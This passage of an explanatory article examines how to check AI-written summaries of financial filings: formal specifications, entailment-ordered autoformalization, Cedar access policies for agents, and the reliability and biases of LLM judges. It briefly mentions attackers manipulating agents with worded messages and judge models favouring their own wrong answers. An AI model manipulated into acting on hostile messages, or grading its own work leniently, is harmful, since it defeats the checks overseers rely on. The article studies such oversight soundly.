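In 48 of the 80, the author had made a mistake that is easy to make in the Lean language. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the requirement was "if … then". A bank could make the same mistake with the rule "if the company has a loan covenant, report its status". With "and", the rule becomes "the company has a loan covenant and the summary reports its status", which no summary of a debt-free company can satisfy. In 12 other problems, missing brackets changed the meaning.

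Another 21 specifications were wrong interpretations of the English description. The audit also found 13 problems in which the reference was sound but the description had a second reasonable reading, so the benchmark marked defensible answers as wrong. One description in the set requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether single-digit months and days are acceptable.

Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. On 34 of the flawed problems, the Claude agent wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. Those proofs were valid, but the programs could still do the wrong thing.

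The audit's results are more encouraging for translation by models. With the simplest prompt, Claude wrote a specification that was a reasonable reading of the description for 147 of the 161 problems, although it could prove only 59 of them equivalent to the reference. The agents themselves judged which readings were reasonable, and Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements, so the 147 is less certain than the count of proofs. Each problem requires only a single short function, and an instruction to mention "any material threat to liquidity" would be considerably harder to translate.

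### Ordering the candidates by strength

A single translation gives little indication of how it might be wrong. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), of AWS, have a language model produce several candidate formulas and compare their logical strength. One formula is stronger than another if it entails the other but is not entailed by it.

Their method does not require a formula that matches the instruction exactly. To enforce an instruction, a checker needs a *sufficient* formula, meaning any output that satisfies the formula also follows the instruction. Someone who relies on an output that already follows the instruction needs a *necessary* formula, which every such output satisfies. In Lahiri's terms, a sufficient formula is complete and a necessary one is sound.

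A solver first works out which candidates entail which. The result is an entailment graph, in which each edge leads from a stronger formula u to a weaker formula v. The solver can build it without the English instruction. A language model then guides two searches through the graph:

- **Downwards, for the weakest sufficient formulas.** At each edge, the model considers only the outputs that v would newly allow, written v ∧ ¬u ("v and not u"). If all of them also satisfy the instruction, the search moves down to v.
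- **Upwards, for the strongest necessary formulas.** At each edge, the model considers what u adds to v, written v ⇒ u ("if v, then u"). If the instruction guarantees this addition, the search moves up to u.

The formulas where the downward search stops are the sufficient frontier, and those where the upward search stops are the necessary frontier. Joining the sufficient formulas with "or" gives φ↓, and joining the necessary ones with "and" gives φ↑. With ctx for the known context, the cases that remain ambiguous are those that satisfy

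φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ ctx

Within the context, an output that satisfies φ↓ follows the instruction, and one that fails φ↑ violates it. The formula φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ describes the outputs in between. If no output can satisfy this formula, the candidates completely settle the instruction's meaning.

### "Mention any material threat to liquidity"

Suppose a bank that is considering a loan gives this instruction. A model might build its candidates from three requirements:

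- M: the summary mentions every risk that management itself calls a material threat to liquidity.
- C: the summary mentions every risk that is reasonably likely to cause a breach of a loan covenant.
- R: the summary mentions every risk to more than 10% of revenue.

Suppose the four candidates are M, M ∧ C, M ∧ R and M ∧ C ∧ R. The last is the strongest and entails the other three. M is the weakest. Neither M ∧ C nor M ∧ R entails the other.

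We assume for now that M ∧ C ∧ R is sufficient and start the downward search there. Moving to M ∧ R would allow summaries that omit a likely covenant breach. A breach may let the lender demand early repayment, so some of these summaries would violate the instruction, and the model should reject the step. Moving to M ∧ C would allow summaries that omit a risk to more than 10% of revenue. Losing that much revenue could leave some companies short of cash, so the model should reject this step too. A direct step to M fails for the same reasons, and φ↓ is M ∧ C ∧ R.

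The upward search starts from M, which the instruction clearly requires. The instruction also seems to require C, since a bank would regard a likely breach as a material threat. It does not always require R, because a company with large cash reserves could lose 10% of its revenue without endangering its liquidity. The search therefore stops at M ∧ C, which is φ↑.

The ambiguous cases are then:

(M ∧ C) ∧ ¬(M ∧ C ∧ R) ∧ ctx = M ∧ C ∧ ¬R ∧ ctx

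These are summaries that meet the first two requirements but omit at least one risk to more than 10% of revenue. The formula raises a precise question for the bank: must a summary mention such a risk even if the risk is unlikely to cause a breach? The bank can answer this without opening the filing, and the answer applies to later filings too.

The invented summary omits the customer that provides 31% of revenue, so it fails R. If losing that customer is reasonably likely to cause a breach, the summary also fails C and violates the instruction. If a breach is unlikely, and management has not called the contract a threat to liquidity, the summary is one of the ambiguous cases. The logic can't determine which of these applies, because someone has to estimate how losing the customer would affect the company's earnings and debt ratios.

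The assumption that M ∧ C ∧ R is sufficient is also doubtful. A company might have a large bond to repay in June or depend on a credit line that its bank is about to withdraw. A summary could satisfy M, C and R and still omit this if management has not called it a material threat. A careful model should therefore reject the strongest candidate, which leaves the method with no safe formula to return.

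Adding requirements could cover the bond and the credit line, but any fixed list would miss other threats. A formula could instead cover every threat by requiring that, for every fact x, if x is a material threat to liquidity, then the summary mentions x. That formula is sufficient and necessary, but it only repeats the instruction in logical notation. Someone would still have to decide which facts are material threats before a solver could use it.

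### A language model still decides what the instruction entails

Acar and Goldweber tested their method on rules for configuring AWS services. One rule requires all methods in a stage of API Gateway, a service that handles requests to other software, to have logging enabled. The largest group of equivalent formulas contained four of the ten candidates. These four accepted a stage with no configured methods, because such a stage has no methods that lack logging. Three other candidates also required at least one method, which was the intended meaning. Choosing the most common formula would have let a violation through, while the entailment graph led to the stricter one.

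The researchers started with 64 rules. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent, so the table shows results only for the other 20. An expert judged these after deploying conforming and violating configurations to AWS to see what each rule allowed.

| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but stricter than necessary | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
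| Most common formula | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model, without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In the last row, the most informative comparison, the model judged each whole formula against the instruction and did much worse than when it judged only the difference between neighbouring formulas. Narrow questions apparently help the model a good deal, although the test had only 20 cases.

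A larger test used 152 statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules. A language model flagged 13 of the selected formulas as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed that 3 were unsafe. In the other 10 cases, none of the candidates was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count these as abstentions and report that at least 149 of 152 selections were safe. But the software assumed the strongest candidates were sufficient and did not itself detect these cases. Counting them as failures would reduce the figure to 139 of 152, or 91%. Nobody inspected the selections that the model did not flag, so there may be more errors.

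Acar and Goldweber checked in Lean a proof that the selected formula is safe to enforce if the language model accepts only entailments that hold, however poor the candidates are. They call such a model "sound", a different property from the soundness of a specification. A model that wrongly rejects a step does less harm, because the search then stops early at a stricter formula than necessary.

There is no proof that the model has this property. It reads the instruction and context in English, and each "should reject" in the liquidity example depends on a judgement made this way. In the 20-case test, the researchers re-examined 30 entailments that the model had accepted. Given the expert's formula in place of the English, a solver could decide 23 of them, and it confirmed 22. The other seven depended on facts that nobody had formalised. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, judged the entailments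 and flagged the suspicious selections, so a misreading at one stage could recur at the others.

### Where translation pays

Translation works best for rules about a limited set of recorded facts. AWS publishes a machine-readable description of every setting its configuration files can contain, so the terms used in the formulas are defined before anyone translates a rule. An eligibility policy such as "Employees may take parental leave after 12 months of service" needs only two dates. Once a personnel officer has approved the formula, a program can apply it to thousands of requests.

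Access rules also suit translation into logic. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), of the company Sondera, translate written rules for AI agents into Cedar, a language for access policies. A separate program then permits or blocks each action the agent attempts. The program still enforces the rules when an attacker manipulates the agent with a cleverly worded message, which is an advantage over putting the rules in the agent's prompt.

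Mondl and colleagues give the example of an agent that works with medical records under a policy of 88 rules. They report that automatic translation covered substantially more of the rules than the 23 that other researchers had coded by hand. A deterministic checker looks for invalid syntax, unknown fields and contradictions. An LLM judge decides whether the Cedar rules match the written policy, so this step again relies on a model's interpretation.

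The reported results do not measure how faithfully the rules translate the policy. On ordinary tasks in one set-up, the Cedar rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A policy that banned all changes would have blocked them too. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change, so the blocks may have been correct. But the study measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether the agent could still do its job. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow policies can lead developers to turn the protection off.

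Filing summaries share some of these advantages. A bank can translate its fixed conventions, such as the rule about customers above 10% of revenue, into logic once and reuse the formulas for every company. An expert would have time to check a dozen such formulas carefully, and the tagged numbers in the filing would supply some of the facts.

The remaining facts are in prose, and a model has to extract them again for each filing and each summary. Suppose a summary includes the sentence "A major customer's contract runs until March". The bank's formula requires mentioned(c) to be true for the 31% customer. One reader would say the sentence mentions the customer, while another would say it doesn't, because it omits the customer's share of revenue and the fact that the contract has not been renewed. The solver accepts the summary under the first reading and rejects it under the second. Its logic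 is valid both times, because mentioned(c) is one of its inputs.

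## How far can one model's judgement of another's summary be trusted?

An LLM judge can assess within seconds, without a formula or a solver, whether the sentence "A major customer's contract runs until March" mentions the customer that provides 31% of revenue. Researchers who test language models on financial documents now rely heavily on such judges and have begun to measure how often experts agree with them.

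### From matching words to checking claims

Before models could judge summaries, researchers compared a summary's words with those of a human-written one. The best-known score based on this comparison is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. Its simplest version is the share of the words in the human summary that also appear in the machine's. Suppose a person wrote "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million". The false sentence "Revenue fell 12% to $560 million" contains five of the six words and scores 83%, while the true sentence "Sales grew by $60 million" contains only "million" and scores 17%.

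A later score, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so "sales" gets credit for matching "revenue". But "rose" and "fell" also have similar representations, because people use them in similar sentences. Both scores are still used. *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* describes a test of financial report summaries that combined them with a language model's review of accuracy, informativeness and coherence.

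*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split model-written biographies into atomic claims, checked each claim against Wikipedia, and scored the biographies by the percentage of claims it supported. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% when people did the checking. An automatic version, in which a language model did the checking, came within two percentage points of the human scores. These scores are averages over a whole set of biographies, where wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones, so the close match doesn't show that the individual verdicts were as accurate.

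Newer systems adapt the method to particular kinds of documents. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which the company Stellaris AI partly funded, describes a system for questions about financial filings. The system sorts each claim into one of six types, such as numerical, comparative or regulatory, and checks each type differently. For a calculated figure such as a gross margin, it selects a formula from a library of 47, finds the inputs in the filing's tables and repeats the calculation. It then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or, if it finds no relevant evidence, unverifiable.

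On a test set of 1,200 answers, FinGround's small detection model had an F1 score of 91.4%, compared with 76.7% for FActScore. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are wrong with the share of wrong claims that the system flags. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 91.4% measures agreement with experts or with GPT-4o, the larger model that supplied the training labels. The difference is probably unimportant, because the detector scored 90.8% against new expert labels for 200 of the answers.

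### Three supported claims

The claim method divides the invented summary as follows:

1. Revenue was $560 million. The figure matches the filing's income statement.
2. Revenue rose 12%. The two filed revenue figures confirm it.
3. The company expects to meet its loan covenant. A passage in management's discussion supports it.

All three claims have support, so the summary scores 100%. Like any rule that tests claims one at a time, the method misses the licence settlement and the unrenewed customer.

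The splitting step also requires judgement. If a model shortens the accurate sentence "Without the licence settlement, revenue rose 3%" to "revenue rose 3%", it creates a false claim, which the check will wrongly count as an error in the summary. For the sentence "Revenue rose 12% because demand was strong", the filing may support both the growth and the strong demand without saying that one caused the other. If the model splits the sentence into those two facts, the unsupported causal claim is never checked.

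The final percentage also depends on how many claims the model divides the summary into. A summary with one false claim scores 67% if the model finds three claims in it and 90% if it finds ten. A bank that required at least 80% would therefore reject the summary in the first case and accept it in the second.

Some financial wording is hard to check even when the claims are clear. Guo and colleagues found that 52% of FinGround's false alarms involved hedged language such as "approximately" or "roughly". Another 31% involved restated figures, which a company has corrected in a later filing. Both the old and the new figure then appear in official documents, so the checker has to determine which one the claim refers to.

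### Rubrics and comparisons

A rubric can require things that are not in the summary. A bank might give the judge three questions to answer with yes or no:

- Does every figure match the filing?
- Does the summary disclose any one-time item that accounts for much of a reported change?
- Does it disclose any serious threat to the company's largest sources of revenue?

The invented summary passes the first question and should fail the other two. The judge still has to interpret "much of" and "serious", but the questions direct it to the facts that the claim method missed. But a rubric, like any list of required items, covers only what its author foresaw.

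Rubrics also contain assumptions about the reader. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score the open-ended tasks in CNFinBench, a test of financial language models. For investment commentary and analyst-style summaries, the rubric covers faithfulness to the views in a reference answer, precise terminology and the logic of the investment case. The model must reproduce technical terms exactly and loses marks for less formal wording. That makes sense for a research department, but a private investor might prefer "money the company could spend today" to "unrestricted cash and cash equivalents", and a summary that used the plainer phrase would lose marks.

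The remaining common method is to show the judge two summaries and ask which is better. People often find this easier than giving a score, because they don't need an absolute standard. Suppose the alternative to the invented summary reads "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million, with three quarters of the increase coming from a one-time licence settlement". Most analysts would prefer it, but it still omits the customer, so winning the comparison doesn't make it good enough for a lender. Comparisons are more useful for choosing between two models or two prompts than for approving a particular summary.

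### Who checks the judge?

Each of these methods ends with a language model interpreting some sentences. Researchers test how reliable that interpretation is by comparing it with experts' verdicts. The experts apply criteria that nobody has fully written down, and they don't always agree. Writing the criteria down to settle their disagreements would produce another rubric that somebody has to interpret. In practice, researchers end this regress by agreeing on whose verdict counts.

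A judge model's measured accuracy depends partly on how researchers combine experts' conflicting scores. In *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025), financial experts graded 124 model answers to questions about SEC filings as incorrect (0), partly correct (1) or fully correct (2). When the experts were split between 1 and 2, the researchers recorded a 2, because an analyst might find such an answer acceptable. They recorded a 0 when the scores were split between 0 and 1, and a 1 in the four cases where the scores ranged from 0 to 2. These choices are sensible, but a stricter team could have recorded the lowest score each time and measured a different accuracy for the same judge.

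GPT-4o, the judge in this study, scored each answer five times on the same scale. The researchers added up the five scores and chose the cut-offs that best reproduced the experts' verdicts. A total of 6 was enough for "fully correct", so an answer could qualify with one score of 2 and four of 1, even though a simple majority vote would have rated it partly correct. The tuned judge is about as lenient as the rule for merging the experts' scores, which suggests that the tuning partly fitted it to that rule.

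The experts in the study also wrote a reference answer for each question, and the judge compared the model's answer with it. One question asks how climate change might affect Coca-Cola financially and operationally. The reference answer mentions extreme weather, disrupted supply chains and the availability and quality of water. The filing pages supplied with the question also mention the cost of ingredients such as sugar cane, new regulations, and damage to the brand if the company misses its environmental goals. A good answer that concentrated on regulation could look incomplete beside the reference. Ben Yoash and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with calculations, since analysts may have more than one correct way to do them. A new filing has no reference summary, so the judge avoids this problem but also lacks the help it had in the experiment.

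Experts can change their own criteria, too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners as they built automatic checks for language model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out some of those criteria only by grading. The researchers call this "criteria drift". A credit officer might read ten summaries before noticing that none of them says when the company's debts fall due, and from then on fail every summary that leaves this out. The first ten verdicts would then follow a different standard from the rest, so a judge that matched every verdict would have to be inconsistent. The officer could regrade the first ten, but the second reading might suggest further criteria.

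### What kappa measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. This percentage can be high by chance. If two graders each pass 90 of 100 summaries at random, they will both pass about 81 and both fail about 1, so they will agree on about 82.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

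κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the two graders agree on 88 of the 100 summaries, when chance alone would produce agreement on 82. Then κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each had passed only 50, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88 agreements would have given κ = 0.76. So 88% agreement can be impressive or fairly poor, depending on how many summaries the graders pass.

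This matters for *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports agreement as a percentage. The benchmark tests 17 language models on questions about SEC filings, and the combined verdicts of three LLM judges label each answer correct, partial, incorrect or a failure. On questions that compare companies, only about 10% of answers were labelled correct. If the only choice were between "correct" and "not correct", a grader who never chose "correct" would therefore agree with those labels on about 90% of answers. The real judges had to distinguish four labels, which makes chance agreement lower, but a percentage alone doesn't show how much lower.

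### How well judges agree with experts in finance

The table shows agreement in the four finance studies.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o with the experts' consensus, 200 answers | κ = 0.87 |
| Guo and colleagues | Three experts with one another, 1,200 answers | κ = 0.83 |
| Ding and colleagues | Three professionals with one another, on the judges' verdicts | κ = 0.58 to 0.84 |
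| Ben Yoash and colleagues | GPT-4o, tuned over five runs, with merged expert scores, 124 answers | 75% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Single judges with human ratings, 4,500 answers | 80% to 90% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weighted panel of three judges with human ratings | 89% to 90% |

The figures for CNFinBench need the most care. Ding and colleagues asked three finance professionals, each with five to ten years' experience, to review a tenth of the judges' work. They report kappas from 0.64 to 0.84 in the text, but their detailed results go down to 0.58, for long conversations. The average was 0.71 for the task closest to summarising. They present these figures as agreement between experts and language models, but in their method they describe computing kappa between pairs of experts who had each assessed the judge's verdicts. If so, kappa measures how far the experts agreed with each other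 about the judge, and it would also be high if all three thought the judge was wrong.

The 75% agreement in the SECQUE study could be too low as a guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which several automatic judges had given different scores, and the answers were therefore harder to grade than usual. It could also be too high, because they set the cut-off points using the same 124 answers on which they then measured agreement. The choice of model mattered much more than the tuning. Agreement fell to 51.5% with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, while a single run of GPT-4o without the tuning reached 71%.

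Jiang and colleagues also used human ratings to tune their panel, searching for the weights that produced the most agreement. GPT-5 had the lowest agreement of the three judges on questions about one passage, at 80%, and the highest on questions that compare companies or years, at 90%. It received 74% of the weight on the comparison questions, where adding the other two judges improved agreement by less than half a percentage point. A bank that picked its judge from the results on the simpler, single-passage questions would not have picked GPT-5, the best of the three on the harder comparison questions.

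All these judges assessed answers to specific questions. "Summarise this filing faithfully" gives a judge much less basis for judging, so agreement on summaries could easily be lower. But the studies used models that are no longer the strongest available, so their figures may understate how well current judges perform.

### How often experts agree with each other

An LLM judge can hardly be expected to agree with every expert when the experts disagree with each other. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations, measures both kinds of agreement. Professionals from each occupation compared pairs of outputs without knowing which came from a model. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, so they disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. An automatic grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time. For a bank that wants a second opinion, the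 grader's agreement rate was only about five percentage points below another professional's, at a small fraction of the cost.

In the FinGround study the judge appears to do better than the experts, with a kappa of 0.87 against their 0.83. One reason is that the 0.87 compares GPT-4o with the experts' consensus, which is usually more reliable than any one of them. Suppose three experts each give the right verdict on a simple yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and their errors are independent:

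- Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong: 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.
- The majority of the three is right when at least two are: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%.

A perfect judge would therefore agree with the majority 97% of the time, far more often than two experts agree with each other. A somewhat worse judge would also exceed the experts' level of agreement, so exceeding it doesn't require superhuman insight. It is weak evidence of the judge's quality unless both agreement rates come from the same kind of comparison.

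Experts and the judge model may also agree because they share a mistake. If everyone trained in finance habitually overlooks a certain kind of note to the accounts, a model that learned from their writing may overlook it too, and agreement between them will still be high.

Guo and colleagues list 12 cases on which GPT-4o and the experts disagreed. Five involved hedged language in risk disclosures, four involved restated figures and three involved dates that the text only implied. GPT-4o was generally stricter than the experts about ambiguous wording. These cases are a small part of the test set, but a filing would report an unrenewed contract in its risk disclosures. A judge can therefore have high average agreement with experts and still be least dependable on the passages that matter most to a lender.

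### Order, length and a model's own writing

Researchers have found biases in how models judge summaries, and these are harder to manage than random errors would be. For example, a judge comparing two summaries may favour the one it receives first, or the one it receives second, regardless of quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 judges on more than 150,000 comparisons and found that this effect was not due to chance. It varied between judges and tasks. The order rarely mattered when one answer was clearly better, but it did when the answers were close in quality, which is when a user most needs help to choose.

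A simple remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same summary wins both times. This doubles the number of comparisons and turns many close cases into ties, which is more accurate than a win that depends on the order.

Length is harder to correct for. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested one model, changing only whether they told it to write more or less. Its win rate in a widely used test with an LLM judge ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. A longer summary may be better precisely because it includes the settlement and the customer, so the same adjustment could make judgements of summaries less accurate. A fairer method is to give both models the same word limit, so that including an extra fact means leaving something else out.

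Judges also tend to favour their own text. Some of this preference is justified, since a strong judge is often a strong writer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and in most cases those answers were better. But stronger models were also more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem.

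Ding and colleagues' study excluded each model from the panel that judged its answers, but in Jiang and colleagues' study, versions of all three judges were also contestants. On that study's questions comparing companies, GPT-5 had 74% of the weight in the panel, and GPT-5 with web search came first with a score of 43.6%, compared with 28.9% for the next model. GPT-5's verdicts agreed with human ratings about 90% of the time on these questions, so bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but an outside judge would have made the result easier to trust.

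Judges seem to be fairly consistent. When Ding and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions, scores changed by an average of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the ranking of the tested models barely moved. In the SECQUE study, GPT-4o gave the same score in all five runs for 85.5% of answers and never gave one answer both a 0 and a 2. But a judge can also make the same mistake consistently. If a judge accepts the invented summary because both statements in it are true, it will probably accept the summary every time it is run.

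### What remains among the summaries that pass

A user cannot tell from a judge's accuracy alone how many flawed summaries get through. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are flawed, and a judge catches 60% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Its accuracy is 84%, but it misses 8 of the 20 flawed summaries.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
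| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 80 summaries that the judge passes, 8 (10%) are flawed. Among all 100 summaries, 20% are flawed, so the judge halves the risk for a reader who sees only passed summaries. Its verdict is right on 84 of the 100, but passing everything would have been right on 80. The kappa between its verdicts and the truth is 0.5.

The 20 flagged summaries include 8 sound ones, so 40% of the warnings are false alarms. This share grows as the summaries improve. If only 5 in 100 were flawed, the same judge would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the other 95, so roughly three warnings in four would be false. Whoever handles the warnings might reasonably start to ignore them. A better summarising model therefore needs a judge that raises fewer false alarms, even if that judge catches no more flaws.

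Users cannot do this calculation from a judge's overall accuracy alone. They need the share of flaws the judge catches, the share of sound summaries it wrongly flags, and the share of all summaries that are flawed. The last is often unknown because experts have to read a sample of summaries alongside the filings to find it.

### Does a second judge help?

Requiring a summary to pass two judges helps only if the second judge catches flawed summaries that the first one misses. Suppose each judge misses 20% of flawed summaries. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of them. If the second judge misses half of the flawed summaries that the first one missed, 10% get through. If the two judges always miss the same ones, 20% still get through.

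The second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge independently flags 10% of sound summaries by mistake, together they flag 19% (1 − 0.9²). If they wrongly flag exactly the same summaries, the figure stays at 10%.

Running the same model again is unlikely to produce independent errors, as GPT-4o's 85.5% unanimity suggests. Two models from different companies should differ more, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. The 4% therefore looks optimistic for any pair of leading models.

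Judges that use different methods are a better choice because they are less likely to miss the same flaws. For example, one could be a program that compares figures with XBRL tags and the other a model that applies a rubric. To measure how often both miss a flaw, a bank should run them on summaries with known flaws and count how many pass both, rather than multiply their separate error rates.

### When a fallible judge is good enough

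An LLM judge can still be useful, because it only needs to be better than what the user would otherwise do, which is often no check at all. In the example of 100 summaries, using the judge means that 8 flawed summaries reach readers instead of 20, but 8 sound ones go back for a second look. If a second look takes a few minutes and a flawed summary could mislead an investor, most people would accept the extra work.

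Guo and colleagues put the cost of a check at only $0.003 per question for FinGround's small model and $0.047 for GPT-4o. An analyst would need hours to compare a summary with a 100-page filing, and might miss something on the last few pages. A fair comparison would be between the judge's error rate and that of a busy analyst with a dozen filings to read, rather than that of three experts with plenty of time.

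A judge is also more useful if it shows its evidence. In a four-week trial of FinGround, 24 analysts at one financial firm submitted 1,847 queries. They especially valued explanations that state the conflict, for example that the source gives $4.2 billion and the answer $4.8 billion. References to a specific table cell let them confirm a claim in seconds instead of minutes. An analyst who can check the evidence this easily doesn't have to trust the verdict. Showing evidence works best for warnings, because people have less reason to look up the evidence for a claim that has passed. The analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, but this count excludes any errors they missed too.

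Measured error rates are often sufficient for decisions about many summaries at once. Suppose one model produces 20 flawed summaries in 100 and another produces 10. The judge with the error rates above would flag 20 summaries from the first model (12 flawed and 8 sound) and 15 from the second (6 flawed and 9 sound). It would understate the difference but identify the better model. This depends on the judge having similar error rates for both models. If it caught only 30% of the first model's flawed summaries, perhaps because it had written them itself, it would flag 14 (6 flawed and 8 sound) and rank the worse model first.

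A bank also has to measure these rates under conditions like those in which it will use the judge. FinGround's detector, which was trained and tested on answers from OpenAI's models, scored three to four F1 points lower on answers from Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bank should therefore measure again when it changes its summarising model, its judge or the kind of filing. It should also do so when staff rewrite prompts until more summaries pass, because a growing share of the remaining flaws will be ones the judge cannot detect.

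A lender deciding on one loan from one summary is in a weaker position. Knowing that 10% of passed summaries are flawed doesn't tell the lender whether this one is, and that average includes both flaws that are easy to catch and flaws that are much harder. FinGround's detector caught about 90% of errors overall but only 71% of those in which the wrong figure was within 5% of the right one. A judge that only checks whether the filing supports each claim will miss every omission like the licence settlement, however well it agrees with experts on everything else.

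## Can every statement be true and the summary still mislead?

The invented summary shows that a summary can mislead even if the filing supports each of its claims, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real filings. In 2026, researchers began to measure this by comparing the decision a reader makes from a summary with the one the same reader makes from the full document.

### Decisions that change with the summary

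*When Summaries Distort Decisions* used 300 management's discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced each document to 20 bullet points with one fact in each, about 4% of the original length.

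The readers were two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading a document, each gave probabilities for three outcomes over the next quarter: "bear" (the shares lose more than 5%), "bull" (they gain more than 5%) and "neutral" (anything between). The researchers averaged three runs and took the most probable outcome as the decision. They then repeated this with the summary in place of the document. If the two decisions differ, the summary has caused a decision flip. For N documents, the flip rate is

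Flip = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[decision from summary i ≠ decision from document i]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A summary with high *information fidelity* preserves the decision that the source supports. This is close to the definition of faithfulness as d(s) = d(F), with a language model and a fixed prompt as the decision rule d.

The plain summaries of management's discussions flipped 31.5% of decisions. Part of this is noise, because a model sometimes decides differently when it rereads the same document, but rereading flipped only 7.0%. For earnings calls, the summaries flipped 24.9% of decisions and rereading flipped 5.7%. Summaries that three other models wrote from the same instruction also flipped more than twice as many decisions as rereading did.

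The flip rate leaves out smaller changes, so the study also measured how far the probabilities moved, using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes). Suppose a reader gives 20% to bear, 50% to neutral and 30% to bull after reading the filing, and 10%, 30% and 60% after reading the summary. The distance is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, and the decision flips from neutral to bull. The average distance for management's discussions was 0.15 with a plain summary and 0.05 with rereading.

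No investor took part in the study, so the 31.5% describes only how two small models respond to summaries. An analyst who reads "revenue rose 12%" might wonder about one-time items and open the filing, which the models could not do. Still, the paper cites Alessa and colleagues (2025), who found that text written by language models could also shift people's buying decisions.

The decision based on the full document may also be wrong. A small model reading a long discussion can overlook something that a good summary would have highlighted, in which case the flip is an improvement. The flip rate therefore measures how often summarising changes a decision, not how often it makes the decision worse.

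### What the summaries left out

A summary could flip a decision by stating something false, omitting something, or both. To find out how much omission contributed, the researchers used a language model to split each document into atomic claims and sort them into headline facts, context and boilerplate. A headline fact is a main signal for investors, such as a rise in revenue. Context, such as a comparison, a caveat or a note that a gain will not recur, changes how a reader should interpret a headline fact. In the invented example, the 12% growth is a headline fact and the licence settlement is context.

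Context made up 25% of the facts in the management's discussions but only 9% of those in the plain summaries, so the summaries lost a much larger share of the context than of the headlines. Earnings calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

The researchers then added the missing context facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. For management's discussions, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%. This difference of about 20 percentage points is good evidence that missing context caused some of the flips. But most decisions stayed flipped even with the context restored, so other causes must also matter, such as the order and emphasis of the remaining facts. For earnings calls, the gap was narrower, at 33% against 19% to 27%.

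On an earnings call, for example, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. It also warned that older programmes could have further problems despite the charges it had already taken on them. One model's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and omitted the warning. Another model's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini's decision was neutral when it read the transcript or the second summary, but bullish when it read the first.

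A strict checker might reject "the main new upside" as an exaggeration, and a lenient one might accept it because management did present Golden Dome as an opportunity. Dropping a qualification often creates borderline claims like this. According to *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found a similar pattern in language models' summaries of scientific studies, which often overgeneralised conclusions by omitting details that limited their scope. For example, a summary might report that a drug lowers blood pressure when the study tested it only on men over 65.

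The same mistake can occur in many places in a filing summary. "Demand from large customers in North America was strong this quarter" can easily become "Demand is strong", which omits the kind of customer, the region and the period. A judge that looks for supporting evidence will find the sentence about strong demand and may pass the claim, although the filing doesn't support it for small customers, Europe or next quarter.

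### Instructions to keep the context

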